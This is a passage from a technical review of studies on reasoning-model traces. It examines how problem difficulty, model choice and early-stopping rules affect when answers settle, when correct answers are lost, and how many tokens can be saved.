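Every MATH-500 problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote an average of 3.7 solutions per response on Levels 1 and 2, and 3.0 on Levels 4 and 5. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 4.6 solutions on the easier levels and 3.9 on the harder ones. Responses still grew longer as the level rose, so each solution to a hard problem was much longer on average.

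Both models had an outcome efficiency below 50 percent at Level 1, lower than their averages over all five levels. Failed problems lower this score, and failures are presumably more common at the higher levels. As problems get harder, the first correct answer therefore probably shifts later in the trace by more than the scores show.

Across whole test sets, the position of the first correct answer follows difficulty more closely than the number of solutions does. QwQ wrote slightly fewer solutions per response on GSM8K than on the harder MATH-500. After the same correction for failures as before, the share of its response that follows the first correct answer falls from about 57 percent on ASDIV to 18 percent on AIME 2024, with GSM8K and MATH-500 in between.

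### Forced answers at five levels

Zhai and colleagues also broke down their MATH-500 results by difficulty level. The table shows the average share of steps that come after the first correct forced answer, with the average number of steps the model took to reach it in brackets.

| Level | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% (1.6) | 94.7% (1.1) | 73.1% (4.5) | 93.9% (1.0) |
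| 2 | 74.5% (2.1) | 94.2% (1.9) | 68.9% (7.2) | 94.6% (1.4) |
| 3 | 74.9% (5.1) | 91.7% (6.0) | 63.8% (13.1) | 92.5% (6.2) |
| 4 | 64.0% (10.1) | 90.2% (10.3) | 48.0% (21.3) | 89.3% (9.5) |
| 5 | 58.9% (19.0) | 84.7% (16.0) | 46.1% (32.3) | 82.6% (30.5) |

All four models have a smaller share at Level 5 than at Level 1. The paper describes the fall as steady, but DeepSeek-R1's share rises until Level 3, and Qwen3's is highest at Level 2.

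Short traces may explain part of this, because a trace with fewer steps has a lower maximum score. At Level 1, Qwen3 needed an average of 1.0 steps, so practically every trace had the highest score its length allowed. This limit lowers scores more on easy problems, where traces are shorter, than on hard ones, so the real decline may be steeper than the table shows.

As problems get harder, the number of steps needed to reach the answer rises much faster than the remaining share of the trace falls. DeepSeek-R1 needed about 12 times as many steps at Level 5 as at Level 1. Total length also grew, but by a smaller factor, so the share fell. Zhai and colleagues write that the share falls only gradually because total length grows faster than the number of steps needed, but that would have made the share rise.

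### More tokens in a smaller share

The share of the trace after the answer can fall even when the model writes just as much after it. Suppose a model always writes 1,000 tokens of checks once it has an answer. If it needs 1,000 tokens to find the answer, the checks make up half the trace, but if it needs 9,000, they make up only 10 percent.

Something close to this happens in the traces that Luo and Chen collected from Qwen3-32B. The table covers attempts that succeeded with both ordinary generation and their shortening method. It shows how many tokens ordinary generation produced before and after the correct answer first appeared, and the last column is calculated from those counts. AMC is an easier contest that students take to qualify for AIME, and HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

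| Benchmark | Accuracy | Traces | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 96.7% | 115 | 1,880 | 3,974 | 68% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.1% | 68 | 5,751 | 3,301 | 36% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2% | 56 | 6,310 | 3,700 | 37% |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.7% | 346 | 2,833 | 2,799 | 50% |
| HMMT 2025 | 53.3% | 19 | 4,000 | 4,973 | 55% |

The share of tokens after the answer fell by almost half from AMC 2023 to AIME 2025, mainly because the number of tokens before the answer more than tripled. The model wrote nearly as many tokens after the answer on AIME as on AMC.

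*Concise-9B* reports that Qwen3.5-9B produced more tokens after the settling point on the hard set than on the easier one (8,677 per trace against 6,849), but these tokens made up a smaller share of the trace (54 percent against 64 percent). The share fell because the tokens before that point nearly doubled, from 3,880 to 7,379.

In this case, a developer who pays by the token could therefore save more per question on the hard problems, even though the model wastes a larger fraction of its reasoning when the problem is easier. The share matters more to someone who wants to know how much of a trace to read before the answer settles.

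### Traces that hit the limit

The ten-percentage-point difference between the two sets in *Concise-9B* also depends heavily on the token limit. Qwen3.5-9B reached the limit on about 17 percent of the hard problems and 5 percent of the others, and its unfinished traces had smaller shares after the settling point than its finished ones.

We can estimate the shares for the finished traces by counting each unfinished one as 32,768 tokens and subtracting it from the totals. This leaves about 63 percent on the hard set and 66 percent on the second set, so most of the gap disappears. The difference is even smaller for the median trace, which settled slightly earlier on the hard set, after 35 percent of its length compared with 37 percent on the second set.

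This doesn't show that difficulty has almost no effect. A model often reaches the limit because a problem is hard, so leaving out the unfinished traces also leaves out many of the problems where we would expect the answer to come latest. Keeping those traces means counting answers forced at the limit as final. The limit affects both the 54 and 64 percent figures and the 63 and 66 percent figures, in different ways.

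Counting the share as zero for traces that were very short or settled only at the end probably hides some of the effect. These made up 12 percent of traces on the hard set and 17 percent on the second set. If the extra zeros on the second set came mainly from short, easy problems, the method understates the share there.

### Missing failures

Most of the other comparisons use only correct traces, which excludes more traces on harder benchmarks. Luo and Chen's AMC row includes 115 of 120 attempts, but their HMMT row includes only 19 of 90, because they required a correct answer with both methods and could locate only integer answers. Those 19 traces average about 9,000 tokens, compared with 16,817 for all HMMT attempts. HMMT's surprisingly high share of 55 percent therefore comes from a small group of unusually short traces and is weak evidence about the contest as a whole.

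AIME 2025 provides a rough test of how much such a selection matters. Qwen3-32B's share there was 32 percent across all 65 correct attempts and 37 percent across the 56 that also succeeded with the shortening method. By subtraction, the nine excluded traces averaged about 15,800 tokens before the answer and 2,600 after it, a share of 14 percent.

Removing nine difficult but successful attempts raised the share by five points. Failed attempts might also have lowered the share if the model had continued until it solved them. Other failures would raise it, because the model writes the correct answer early and later abandons it. But traces that never contain the correct answer have no position to measure, and they are likely to be most common on the hardest problems.

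The same selection affects the results by level. R1-Distill-7B has the steepest fall in Zhai and colleagues' table, but the table includes only correct attempts, which made up 58 percent of the model's MATH-500 attempts and 24 percent of the longest tenth of its traces. The Level 5 figure of 46 percent is an average over only the problems at that level that the model could solve within 8,192 tokens. If the failed traces used more of their length to reach an answer, as the nine AIME traces did, the share after the answer falls more with difficulty than the table shows.

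### Problems that are hard in different ways

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports the clearest exception to the usual trend. On its three hard benchmarks, about 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning comes after the last switch in the smoothed answers, or 16 to 50 percent without smoothing.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changes | Tokens after last switch | The same, smoothed |
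|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 660 (16%) | 1,654 (33%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 1,608 (46%) | 2,259 (60%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 1,186 (50%) | 1,765 (67%) |

The share of the trace after the final answer first appears is largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model almost always fails, and smallest on AIME 2026, where it does best. Including the traces whose answer never changed would not reverse this order. If the published shares are averages over the other traces, including them would make the unsmoothed figures about 39 percent for AIME 2026, 65 percent for GPQA Diamond and 70 percent for Humanity's Last Exam.

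This is partly because a model that can't solve a problem may keep a wrong first guess to the end. Multiple-choice questions make this easier because they always give the model a plausible option to keep. On a competition problem, the model is more likely to replace its first guess once it has done some of the calculation.

The reason a problem is hard also matters. Written working helps a great deal on AIME, as Song and colleagues' test without reasoning showed, but it probably helps much less when the model lacks specialised knowledge. Both kinds of problem lower accuracy, but only the first gives the model much reason to change its answer late in the trace. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so its exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap between 16 and 50 percent is large.

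Human difficulty labels have a similar weakness. The levels in MATH-500 describe how hard a problem is for students, and different topics are hard for different models. Among MATH-500 subjects, precalculus had the smallest share of steps after the first correct forced answer for DeepSeek-R1 (59.9 percent) but the second largest for Qwen3 (94.4 percent).

Zhai and colleagues ranked the seven subjects by this share for each model and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.89 between DeepSeek-R1 and the model distilled from it, but only 0.07 between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. If the share depended only on the problems, the second pair of rankings should have been much more alike.

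The length of a model's own traces may be a better guide to what that model finds hard. For each of the four models, subjects with longer traces tended to have a smaller share of the trace after the answer, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.79. Extra length alone would have produced the opposite result, because if the first correct forced answer comes at the same point, a longer trace has a larger share after it. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only seven subjects, and they again cover only correct traces.

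### Difficulty or the model

Two of the studies disagree about how much difficulty matters. Boppana and colleagues argue that difficulty largely determines whether a model has its answer before the text reveals it. DeepSeek-R1's score for performative reasoning was high on MMLU-Redux and almost zero on GPQA Diamond. Both benchmarks have four options per question, so guessing can't easily explain the difference.

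The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. Boppana and colleagues note that MMLU questions mainly require recall, whereas GPQA questions require several steps of reasoning. They also trained their probes on MMLU before applying them to GPQA, which could have made the probes less accurate there. This is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ, because fine-tuning on 20 questions made almost no difference and forced answers gave nearly the same scores.

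A second comparison keeps the questions the same and changes the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 could predict the final answer accurately from early in the trace. The probe for the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. This fits the idea that a question is harder for a weaker model and takes more written reasoning to answer. But the three distilled models between 7 and 32 billion parameters behaved similarly, so the effect doesn't vary smoothly with size.

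Results for the Qwen3 family are also mixed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that on numeric problems, the share after the last switch rose with model size, from 43 percent at 4 billion parameters to 46 percent at 8 billion and 50 percent at 14 billion. On multiple-choice questions, it stayed between 35 and 36 percent for all three models.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the commitment boundary more than difficulty does. Across benchmarks from MATH-500 to AIME 2025, the boundary ranged from 13 to 23 percent for Gemma 4 and from 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b, so the two models' ranges don't overlap.

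The two studies disagree partly because they selected traces differently. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model was already correct without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues kept such traces, and the many MMLU-Redux questions on which the probe was confident from the start probably account for much of their contrast between easy and hard questions. Scalena and colleagues' results are therefore more informative about problems that require some reasoning.

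Their rules also removed different traces for each model, including more than half of Gemma 4's on AIME 2025. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from a different mix of problems.

Even so, other data support their view that the model matters a great deal. In Zhai and colleagues' results by level, a model's share varies by 10 to 27 points across levels, while the share at a given level varies by 23 to 42 points across models. QwQ-32B's share on the hardest problems, 84.7 percent, is larger than DeepSeek-R1's at any level. The scores from Boppana and colleagues also vary by model, with gpt-oss-120b scoring far higher than DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond.

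Model family is probably too broad an explanation, because Scalena and colleagues tested only one model from each family, and training can change the share within a family. In *Concise-9B*, further training of Qwen3.5-9B on its own short solutions lowered the share after the settling point from 54 to 41 percent on the hard set and from 64 to 48 percent on the second set. Both drops are larger than the difference between the two sets, before or after the training.

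Changing the reasoning effort setting can have a similar effect without any new training. On equally difficult numeric problems, 25 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning came after the last switch at medium effort and 40 percent at high effort. The number of tokens after the last switch rose from 307 to 824.

So neither difficulty nor the model is enough to predict where the answer will settle. If a developer tried to save tokens by cutting every trace at 40 percent of its expected length, the cut would come after the average commitment boundary for Gemma 4 but before it for gpt-oss-20b on all four benchmarks.

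## What happens to a correct answer when reasoning continues

A model that keeps reasoning after it reaches the correct answer can confirm that answer or replace it with a wrong one. If its answer is wrong, further reasoning can correct it. Estimates of how often each happens differ widely, partly because some researchers track the answers a model writes as it reasons and others force it to answer before it has finished.

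### What models write after an answer

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide the traces of four large open-weight models into sub-thoughts, each a self-contained passage that arrives at an answer. Gemini also labelled how each sub-thought relates to earlier ones. A verification confirms the previous answer, a correction replaces it, a backtrack returns to an earlier path, a branch tries a new approach, and a sidetrack adds nothing. Step 8 of the invented trace, which rereads the question and checks the condition on b, is a verification.

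Traces that contained at least three different answers showed two patterns. Qwen3-235B-A22B was an "Explorer". It often found the correct answer early, then tried alternatives and sometimes abandoned the correct one. The other three models showed "Late Landing". Their early answers were rarely right, and they usually reached the correct answer last, then checked it repeatedly.

On questions about dates hundreds or thousands of days apart, continued reasoning made Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Explorer, less accurate, but was mostly unnecessary for Qwen3-32B, a Late Landing model. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues made the models answer after each sub-thought. Qwen3-235B-A22B was right 63 percent of the time after eight sub-thoughts but only 53 percent after its full traces, while Qwen3-32B scored 85 percent after eight and 84 percent after full traces. The researchers chose the eighth sub-thought after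 seeing the results, which probably makes early stopping look slightly better than it is, but a ten-point drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### When the first guess disagrees with the reasoning

Dang and colleagues argue that a model sometimes rechecks the answer it has worked out because that answer differs from its first guess. To find the first guess, they made the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then measured how far these answers were from its final answer. Across three models and three test sets, traces were 21 to 43 percent longer for the half of the questions with the larger gap than for the other half. The first written answer came at about the same point in both halves, so most of the extra text came after it.

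This is only a correlation, so they ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the trace contained an answer, then let the model continue. The text after the answer shrank by 31 to 53 percent, depending on the test set. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on two letter-counting sets and rose on the three harder sets. On AIME 2025, it rose from 36.7 to 46.7 percent, a gain of three problems out of 30.

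Deleting the question removes the source of the first guess, but it also prevents the model from checking its answer against the question, so the model may have written less because it had less to check. The second experiment is more convincing because it changed the guess and left the question in place. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements that gave either right or wrong answers to particular letter-counting questions, then asked it those questions. As a baseline, they used models fine-tuned on statements about other questions.

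Wrong statements made the responses 28 percent longer than the baseline and lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 83.4 percent. Correct statements made the responses 31 percent shorter and raised accuracy from 67.0 to 76.6 percent. These lengths include the text before the first answer, which a correct guess might also shorten. Still, the results are good evidence that a wrong first guess can cause extra reasoning and more mistakes, at least on letter counting.

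In the invented trace, the model first guessed 49 but reached 70 by reasoning. If Dang and colleagues are right, this difference made the model more likely to write "wait" at step 8, although it had made no mistake by then.

### How often a written answer changes

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used gpt-oss-120b to find every line that states a possible answer to the problem, and called the text between two successive answers a reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged. The share that changed a wrong answer to a correct one was mostly below 2 percent.

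These percentages understate how useful later reasoning is. Most reflections follow an answer that is already correct, so there is no error to fix. The extraction prompt also counted every restatement as a new answer. If a model writes "so the answer is 70" and then puts 70 in a box, that counts as a reflection confirming the answer, even if the model checked nothing in between.

A better test is how many of the errors in the first answers are gone in the final answers. The table gives the accuracy of both for four of the models, along with the net reduction in errors calculated from them.

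| Model | MATH-500, first to final | Errors removed | AIME 2025, first to final | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% to 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% to 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% to 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% to 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% to 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% to 77.0% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 85.2% to 90.8% | 38% | 33.8% to 35.4% | 2% |

On MATH-500, continued reasoning removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but on AIME 2025 it removed at most a tenth. Perhaps errors on easier problems are more often slips that a recheck can catch. But a few misread lines could also account for a good part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500, because only 5 to 15 percent of first answers were wrong and human checkers rejected about 6 percent of the answers that gpt-oss-120b extracted.

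On these problems, continuing past the first answer usually improved accuracy. The final answers were more accurate than the first ones in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and test set, and less accurate in three. These are net changes, so even where accuracy rose, many correct first answers could have become wrong while slightly more wrong ones were corrected.

### What training on reflections improves

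If reflections seldom change an answer, why do models trained on traces full of them do better? To investigate, Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two conventional models on every version, each with 28 million tokens of text.

Models trained on Qwen3-8B traces with six answers each scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces with one. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. In two models trained further by reinforcement learning, first answers likewise improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflections added at most 0.3.

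They also varied how many of the training traces contained a successful correction, from none to all. This had no clear effect on how often the trained models corrected themselves. When an answer was wrong, the next one was right only about 4 to 6 percent of the time.

So later text can be useful for training even when it changes nothing in its own trace. Kang and colleagues suggest that it exposes a model to a wider range of approaches. Another possibility is that the models learned to check their work but did so before stating a full answer. If a model catches a sign error halfway through a derivation, the correction counts toward a better first answer rather than as a repair.

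### Continuing from the same point

In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) directly measured what a particular stretch of text contributes, which comparing first and final answers can't show. They stopped traces on GSM8K and MATH-500 every 256 tokens and forced an answer. From each stopping point, they then generated four 256-token continuations and forced an answer after each one.

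Continuations changed a correct forced answer to a wrong one 1.4 percent of the time for Qwen3-8B and 1.9 percent for R1-Distill-7B. They corrected a wrong forced answer 26.6 and 18.9 percent of the time, respectively. Correct answers were much more common than wrong ones at these checkpoints, but the counts in the paper still imply two to three corrections for every correct answer lost.

The repair rates are far above the 4 to 6 percent that Kang and colleagues found, mainly because they include cases where the model corrected no mistake. A forced answer can be wrong just because the model is halfway through the calculation, and finishing the calculation then counts as a repair.

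The losses are more informative because they barely depended on the length of the continuation. In a test on 200 problems, repairs for Qwen3-8B rose from 19.0 percent with 128 extra tokens to 36.0 percent with 512, while losses stayed at about 1.6 percent. This suggests that many losses are brief, like the wrong answer after step 3 of the invented trace, and that the correct answer soon returns. If each stretch of reasoning permanently ruined a few correct answers, losses should have grown with length.

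Correct answers that had been stable for several checkpoints were also less likely to be lost. Losses were more frequent on MATH-500, the harder of the two benchmarks, where at least one of the four continuations lost the correct answer about 6 to 7 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 percent on GSM8K.

### Harmful overthinking

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They look for the first correct forced answer in each trace, starting from the empty prefix. They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

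The invented trace shows verbose overthinking, because its forced answer is first correct after step 2 and its final answer, 70, is also correct. It would have shown harmful overthinking if the model had stopped after step 3, when its forced answer was 49, which is wrong.

The harmful rate $H$ is the share of all questions that show harmful overthinking. Let $\tau$ be the first step with a correct forced answer, with $\tau = \infty$ if there is none, and let $z_N$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Over a set of questions $D$,

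$$H = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\tau(x) < \infty \ \text{and}\ z_N(x) = 0\right]$$

Most of their experiments used questions with images. Across five models and six benchmarks, stopping each trace at its first correct forced answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the gain would have been between 4 and 8 points. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with figures, the accuracy of the model R1-VL would have risen from 52.8 to 68.5 percent.

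The gains were larger still for two models on text-only questions:

| Model | Benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct answer | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column adds no new information, because the gain from perfect stopping always equals $H$, apart from rounding. Perfect stopping succeeds on the traces that end correctly, since it can stop at the end, and on the traces that were correct earlier but end wrong. The second group is $H$. The paper presents high harmful rates and large gains from stopping as separate findings, though both are the same measurement.

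The AIME results also seem to come from very few traces. Caldarella and colleagues don't give the number, but it can't be 30, one for each problem, because 58.3 percent of 30 is 17.5. The smallest samples that fit the figures are 12 traces for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. Two attempts per problem for Qwen3 and three for InternS1 would also fit, but only if every count behind the percentages happened to be a multiple of five. With 12 traces, the rise from 58.3 to 91.7 percent is a difference of four traces.

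Qwen3's score of 25 percent without reasoning is another reason for caution. It is surprisingly high, since Dang and colleagues found that three other models got at most 3 percent of AIME 2024 right without reasoning. Qwen3 may have seen some of the 2025 problems in training, or the sample may have been unusually easy.

### How much of the harm is real

Perfect stopping chooses the stopping point in hindsight, so lucky guesses inflate $H$ and the gain equally. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 126 steps, so it had about 126 chances to pick the correct answer from four options.

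Forced answers change much less often than independent guesses would. Otherwise, nearly every trace would have been correct at some point. Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 44.2 percent of the GPQA questions, and half of those traces had been correct earlier. But very few changes are needed to produce that share. If each wrong trace had also passed through one or two of the other three options at random, about half would have included the correct one.

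Results on the image benchmarks raise the same doubt. On VMCBench, a multiple-choice set, ThinkLite-VL scored 75.7 percent with no reasoning, 75.1 percent with full traces and 84.3 percent with perfect stopping. Reasoning hardly changed its accuracy, so about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, but $H$ counts only the answers that became wrong.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that if the correct answers were blind guesses, random changes should do the most damage on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is most likely to be right. Instead, they found a harmful rate of 0.24 on free-form questions and 0.11 on multiple-choice ones. This is a reasonable argument, and the AIME results also support it, since a random three-digit number is almost never right.

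But it doesn't settle the matter, because the two formats contain different questions. If the free-form questions were harder, more of their traces would have ended with a wrong answer, and only those traces can count as harmful. If their traces were longer, the models would also have had more chances to reach the correct answer along the way. A free-form guess is also rarely random, because the problem often leaves only a few plausible values.

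For a fairer test, researchers could ask the same questions in both formats and cut each trace the same number of times. They could also count how often traces that end correctly pass through the wrong answer the model gives most often in other attempts. If this happens about as often as traces that end incorrectly pass through the correct answer, the model is moving among several candidates and is no more likely to abandon the correct one than a wrong one.

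The paper also reports that the probability of still being correct falls to about 20 percent about 100 steps after the first success. Most of the image traces were far shorter, so this figure probably applies to a small group of long and difficult ones.

Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct prefix with the end of the trace in 4,842 harmful cases and classify the error. It classified most as misread images or faulty logic, and few as calculation errors. In one example, the model correctly counted six bricks, then changed its answer to five after reasoning that two were missing on the right. Later reasoning clearly spoiled a correct answer in that case. However, the judging model had to choose an error type for every case, so it would have assigned one even when the earlier correct answer was a guess.

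### Losses that happen again

Gemma 4-12B reached the correct answer while reasoning but ended with a wrong one on 14.9 percent of 1,198 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. When it attempted those questions again from the start, it lost a correct answer 46.8 percent of the time, far more often than on other questions. This recurrence makes it less likely that the losses were accidents. In about a quarter of the repeat attempts, it had given the lost answer a probability above 90 percent.

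One explanation for why a model repeatedly reaches a correct answer and then abandons it is "fragile correctness", a state in which the model favours the correct answer but further reasoning tends to lead it away. But a question that is hard for the model would also produce this pattern, because the model would keep switching between the same few answers. Sampling many continuations from the point where the answer was correct wouldn't fully separate the two explanations, since most continuations of a lucky guess should also end in a wrong answer.

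*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about turning points in general. It compares continuing from a prefix with restarting the problem, using the same total number of tokens for each. Most of the apparent turning points within traces were effects of the token budget. A model may seem to make a breakthrough at a certain step when a fresh attempt of the same total length would have done just as well.

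*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) provides better evidence of real losses. It had models complete their AIME 2024 traces from many intermediate points and took the most common answer. In some cases, the most common answer was correct although the original trace ended with a wrong one. The reverse never occurred. A single lucky guess can't produce this result, because the correct answer has to come up more often than any other.

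### Correct ideas in failed traces

A failed trace can also contain the beginning of a correct solution that the model never finished. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They divide a response into thoughts, which are lines of reasoning separated by real changes of approach, and look for the first thought that could lead to the correct answer. Over $N$ incorrect responses, the underthinking score is

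$$\xi_{UT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\hat{T}_1}{T_1} + \frac{\hat{T}_2}{T_2} + \cdots + \frac{\hat{T}_N}{T_N}\right)$$

where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens and $\hat{T}_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If there is no such thought, $\hat{T}_i = T_i$.

In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview started well by recognising that two equations described ellipses, but it then moved through 24 other thoughts and ended with a guess. The first thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the underthinking score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. If the model had been forced to answer at that point, it might still have been wrong, because it had an approach but not yet a result. Underthinking therefore differs from harmful overthinking, where the model has to produce the correct answer itself.

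Wang, Liu and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of incorrect responses contained at least one correct thought. They gave two other models the reference answer and had them judge whether each thought could lead to it. In a check on 90 thoughts, this method misclassified 18 percent of the incorrect ones as correct. If such mistakes were independent, a response with six thoughts, all incorrect, would have a 70 percent chance of appearing to contain a correct one. The true share could therefore be much lower.

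The scores for individual models are also uncertain because they are based on few incorrect responses. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37 percent on about eight incorrect responses and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 65 percent on about 16, judging by their accuracies. A separate experiment more firmly supports the idea that models abandon promising approaches. When the researchers made QwQ less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", its accuracy rose on all the difficult test sets.

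Correct answers can go unused on very easy questions too. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, gave 28 reasoning models 422 questions that small conventional models answer reliably. Most of the larger models scored above 99 percent, but a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.5 percent. Some of the wrong replies followed traces that mentioned the correct answer. In one case, the model worked out the answer but abandoned it after repeated checks. In another, the model mentioned the correct answer but rejected it outright, so a search for the first correct answer in the trace would have found one that the model never accepted.

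## What is lost when reasoning is stopped at the answer

Cutting a trace at its settling point does not change accuracy, because the forced answer there equals the final answer by definition. Cutting at the first correct forced answer would raise accuracy, as the results on perfect stopping showed. But both are hindsight stopping, which is impossible while the model is still writing.

*Concise-9B* calculates that cutting every Qwen3.5-9B trace at its settling point would leave 44 percent of the tokens on the hard set and 35 percent on the second set. But the settling point can be identified only in hindsight, and every practical alternative loses some of the saving, some of the accuracy, or both.

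### Waiting for the answer to repeat

A stopping rule that doesn't rely on hindsight can force answers as the model writes and stop it when several in a row agree. Xin Liu and Lu Wang proposed such a rule in 2025. By default, it forces an answer at every sentence boundary and stops the model after ten matching answers. On Qwen3.5-9B, *Concise-9B* tests a coarser version that forces an answer every 2,048 tokens and stops the model after two or three matches.

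| Stopping rule | Hard set: accuracy change | Hard set: tokens used | Second set: accuracy change | Second set: tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling point, in hindsight | 0 | 44% | 0 | 35% |
| Three matching answers | −9.2 points | 45% | −2.4 points | 56% |
| Two matching answers | −13.7 points | 30% | −4.5 points | 40% |

On the hard set, waiting for three matching answers uses almost as many tokens as hindsight stopping but loses 9.2 points. The rule must therefore stop some traces before the answer has settled and others long after. Some of the late stops are unavoidable, because the third forced answer comes only after 6,144 tokens.

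The early stops happen because provisional answers repeat too. In the invented trace, the forced answer is 49 both before any reasoning and after step 1, so a rule that requires two matches would stop there with the wrong answer. A rule that requires three would stop at step 6 with 70, two steps after the settling point. Requiring more matches makes a wrong stop less likely but reduces the saving, and no fixed number is safe for every trace.

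Min and colleagues found much heavier losses when they reproduced the agreement rule. The average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking over five benchmarks fell from 81.7 to 23.2 percent, and the model solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 or 2025. The rule removed 91 percent of the tokens, so it must have stopped most traces very early. Ten sentences can take only a few hundred tokens, and a model may well keep the same guess for that long while it sets up a problem. The wide spacing in *Concise-9B* probably prevented a similar loss by giving every trace a minimum length.

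Caldarella and colleagues report smaller losses on questions with images, where traces are short. Stopping after five unchanged answers reduced the average trace from 17.2 lines to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Stopping after two reduced the trace to 5.1 lines and accuracy to 63.2 percent.

The researchers also report that harmful overthinking, in which a trace reaches the correct answer but ends with a wrong one, rose from 10.1 percent of questions to 18.4 percent with the five-answer rule and 14.1 percent with the two-answer rule. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. With full traces, 66.5 percent of questions ended correctly and another 10.1 percent had been correct earlier, so 76.6 percent were correct at some point. Shortening the same traces can't raise that total, but under the five-answer rule the same sum is 82.7 percent. Perhaps the researchers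 generated new traces for this test or counted harm differently. The fall in accuracy is safer to rely on than the rise in harmful overthinking.

Looking for repetition in the text, without forcing answers, works even less well. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. On 450 MATH-500 attempts, this removed 68 percent of the words and reduced accuracy from 72.5 to 32.5 percent, because the model routinely restates intermediate results before the last calculation.

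Agreement is more useful for deciding whether to trust a finished trace. A common way to improve accuracy is to run a model twice and add a third attempt if the answers differ. *Concise-9B* skips the second attempt when a trace's final answer matches its own last two forced answers. Each trace still runs to its end, so answers that settle late are not lost. In a test of the more concise model on 2,310 problems, this method solved 1,979, compared with 1,984 for the usual method, and used 33 percent fewer tokens.

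### Looking for other signs that the model has finished

Min and colleagues argue that a stable answer is not enough reason to stop, because a model can be ready to answer while it is still exploring the problem. Their method, PUMA, therefore looks first for reasoning that repeats itself. A small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity, flags a step that adds little to the one before it. PUMA forces an answer only after a step is flagged. It stops the reasoning if the model's confidence exceeds 98 percent and, at the next flagged step, the answer is the same and confidence has not dropped substantially. A fallback rule ends long traces that keep repeating themselves.

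PUMA saved an average of 26 percent of tokens across five models and five benchmarks. The paper describes accuracy as preserved, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking the average rose slightly, from 81.7 to 82.5 percent. But this average gives the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. The model gained 6.7 points on AIME 2024, or two problems, and lost 2.7 points on the much larger OlympiadBench. The other two models with detailed results in the main text also gained on AIME 2024 and lost one or two points on OlympiadBench. PUMA is far safer than the agreement rule, but it probably causes a small loss of accuracy that the average doesn't show.

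Each part of PUMA contributes to its accuracy. For R1-Distill-7B, forcing an answer at every step, not just the repetitive ones, lowered average accuracy from 60.2 to 56.1 percent. Removing the confidence requirement lowered it to 53.7 percent. Frequent forced answers can also use more tokens than they save. DEER, an older rule that stops when confidence in a forced answer is high enough, made one 8-billion-parameter model use more than four times as many tokens on GPQA Diamond as it used with no stopping rule.

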